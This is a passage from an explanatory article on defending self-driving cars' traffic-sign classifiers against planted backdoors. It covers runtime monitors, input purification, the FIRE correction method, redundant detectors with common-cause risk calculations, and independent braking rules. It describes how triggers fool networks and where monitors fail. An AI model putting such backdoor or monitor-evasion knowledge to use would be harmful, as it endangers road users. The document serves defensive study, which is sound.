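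Road pictures don't appear to meet those assumptions. No known formula uses a network's answers on unrelated random pictures to work out whether a given picture contains a stop sign. The paper contains theorems rather than tests on real networks, and calls them preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help in practice.

### Monitors and corrections while driving

Other defences examine each picture as the car drives. SRI, a research institute in IARPA's programme, trained a monitor that compares the network's internal values for the current picture with those for up to 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and another corrects the internal values before the network finishes its calculation. SRI developed both on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of which had been tampered with.

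| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, tampered networks | Clean accuracy, untampered networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Like weight analysis, the monitor had to be trained on examples of tampered networks. Its performance also depended on its reference pictures. In a separate comparison, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different kind of data, and to 26% when five of the 300 pictures contained triggers.

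With 300 reference pictures, the rejecting version made the right decision 90% of the time. A car's camera would need much higher accuracy. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of clean frames raises 72 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one per 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 72 million frames. In practice, false alarms would come in bursts, because consecutive frames are so similar. The car also needs something safe to do after an alarm, since it can't just ignore a sign.

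*Input purification* tries to remove the trigger from the picture. A team from Boston University blurred pictures or filtered out their finest detail, because many triggers have sharp edges. Blurring is quick, but it is unlikely to remove a trigger that tints the whole scene, and it can erase a distant sign. ZIP, a more elaborate method, reconstructs the picture with an image-generating network. This takes about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres.

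*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster correction, based on the finding that a trigger often shifts a network's internal values in roughly the same direction, whatever the rest of the picture shows. FIRE estimates this direction by comparing the average internal values of suspicious pictures with those of 100 clean ones, and by measuring how the values change when it blurs a suspicious picture and alters its colours. It then tries subtracting the direction at several layers, from early to late, and outputs the first label that differs from the network's original answer.

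Without a defence, a traffic-sign network with a *BadNets*-style backdoor correctly labelled only 4% of pictures with the trigger. ZIP raised this to 6%. FIRE reached 77% on the first suspicious picture and 87% by the tenth, as its estimate improved. FIRE did worse on a trigger that slightly warps the picture, reaching 20% at first and 42% by the tenth, compared with 31% for ZIP. FIRE beat ZIP in nine of 21 combinations of network, data and attack on the first picture, and in all 21 by the tenth.

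After a start-up period of about a quarter of a second, FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per picture, which fits within the 50 milliseconds between frames. But the pictures were small and FIRE ran on a data-centre graphics card, so a car's computer could take longer to process large camera pictures. Ten frames take only half a second to arrive, but ten frames of one sign are much more alike than ten different test pictures, so they may give a poorer estimate of the direction.

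FIRE also depends on another detector to pick out the suspicious pictures. A false alarm could be dangerous, because FIRE searches for a correction that changes the label, and changing a correct label makes it wrong. Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE for cases where the system must produce an answer, but a car could also slow down when the label changes instead of relying on either answer.

### Separate detectors and shared causes

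A car can also tolerate a tampered network if another part of the system catches the error. Suppose a car has two stop-sign detectors and stops if either of them reports a sign. An attacker tries to plant the sticker backdoor in both, with one chance in 1,000 of succeeding with each. If the two attempts are independent, both succeed with a probability of

$$0.001\times0.001=0.000001$$

or one in a million.

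Now suppose both developers buy their labels from the same firm, and one in ten successful attacks on a detector comes through that firm and affects both. If $p$ is the chance of success with each detector and $\beta$ is the share due to the common cause, the chance that both fail is about

$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2=0.0001+0.0009^2\approx0.000101$$

or one in 9,900. The shared supplier has made a joint failure about 100 times more likely, although each detector is exactly as reliable as before. A third detector trained on the same labels would hardly help, because the common cause would affect it too. Reducing $\beta$ from 10% to 1% would bring the risk for two detectors down to one in 91,000. It makes more sense to spend money on a separate labelling firm than on another network with the same labels.

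Labels are only one possible common cause. Two detectors may start from the same public network, receive updates signed with the same key or run on the same computer. Tao and colleagues found that they can also share natural backdoors.

The rule for combining the detectors also determines which errors a single tampered detector can cause. If the car stops when either of two detectors reports a stop sign, a tampered one can't make the car miss a real sign, but it can make the car brake on an open road by reporting a sign that isn't there. Requiring both detectors to agree protects against these false stops but allows a tampered detector to make the car miss a real sign. A majority vote of three detectors protects against both errors as long as only one is tampered with, but the car must run three networks on every frame.

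Lidar and radar share fewer causes of failure with a camera network, because a sticker that changes how the network labels a truck doesn't change the distance these sensors measure to it. They can't replace a second sign detector, though, and they help only if their data bypasses the tampered network.

To act on their measurements without relying on a trained network, the car can use a simple braking rule. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

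$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, this is about 15 metres at 50 km/h and 54 metres at 100 km/h. The rule brakes whenever lidar or radar measures a solid object in the car's path within that distance, whatever the camera network outputs. It takes a few lines of ordinary program code, which a reviewer can read and test.

The rule can brake for a harmless object, such as a plastic bag, and a driver behind may not react in time. Making the rule less sensitive reduces this risk but increases the chance of missing a real obstacle. The rule also doesn't account for right of way. If a sticker makes the vision system miss a stop sign, the car may still enter the junction, and the rule will act only once a crossing vehicle is in the car's path, which may be too late to prevent a collision. A second rule could make the car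 stop at every permanent stop sign on its map.

Both rules should run on a separate computer with its own connection to the brakes and its own update key. Otherwise, an attacker who gains control of the main computer could change the network's weights and switch off the rules in the same break-in.
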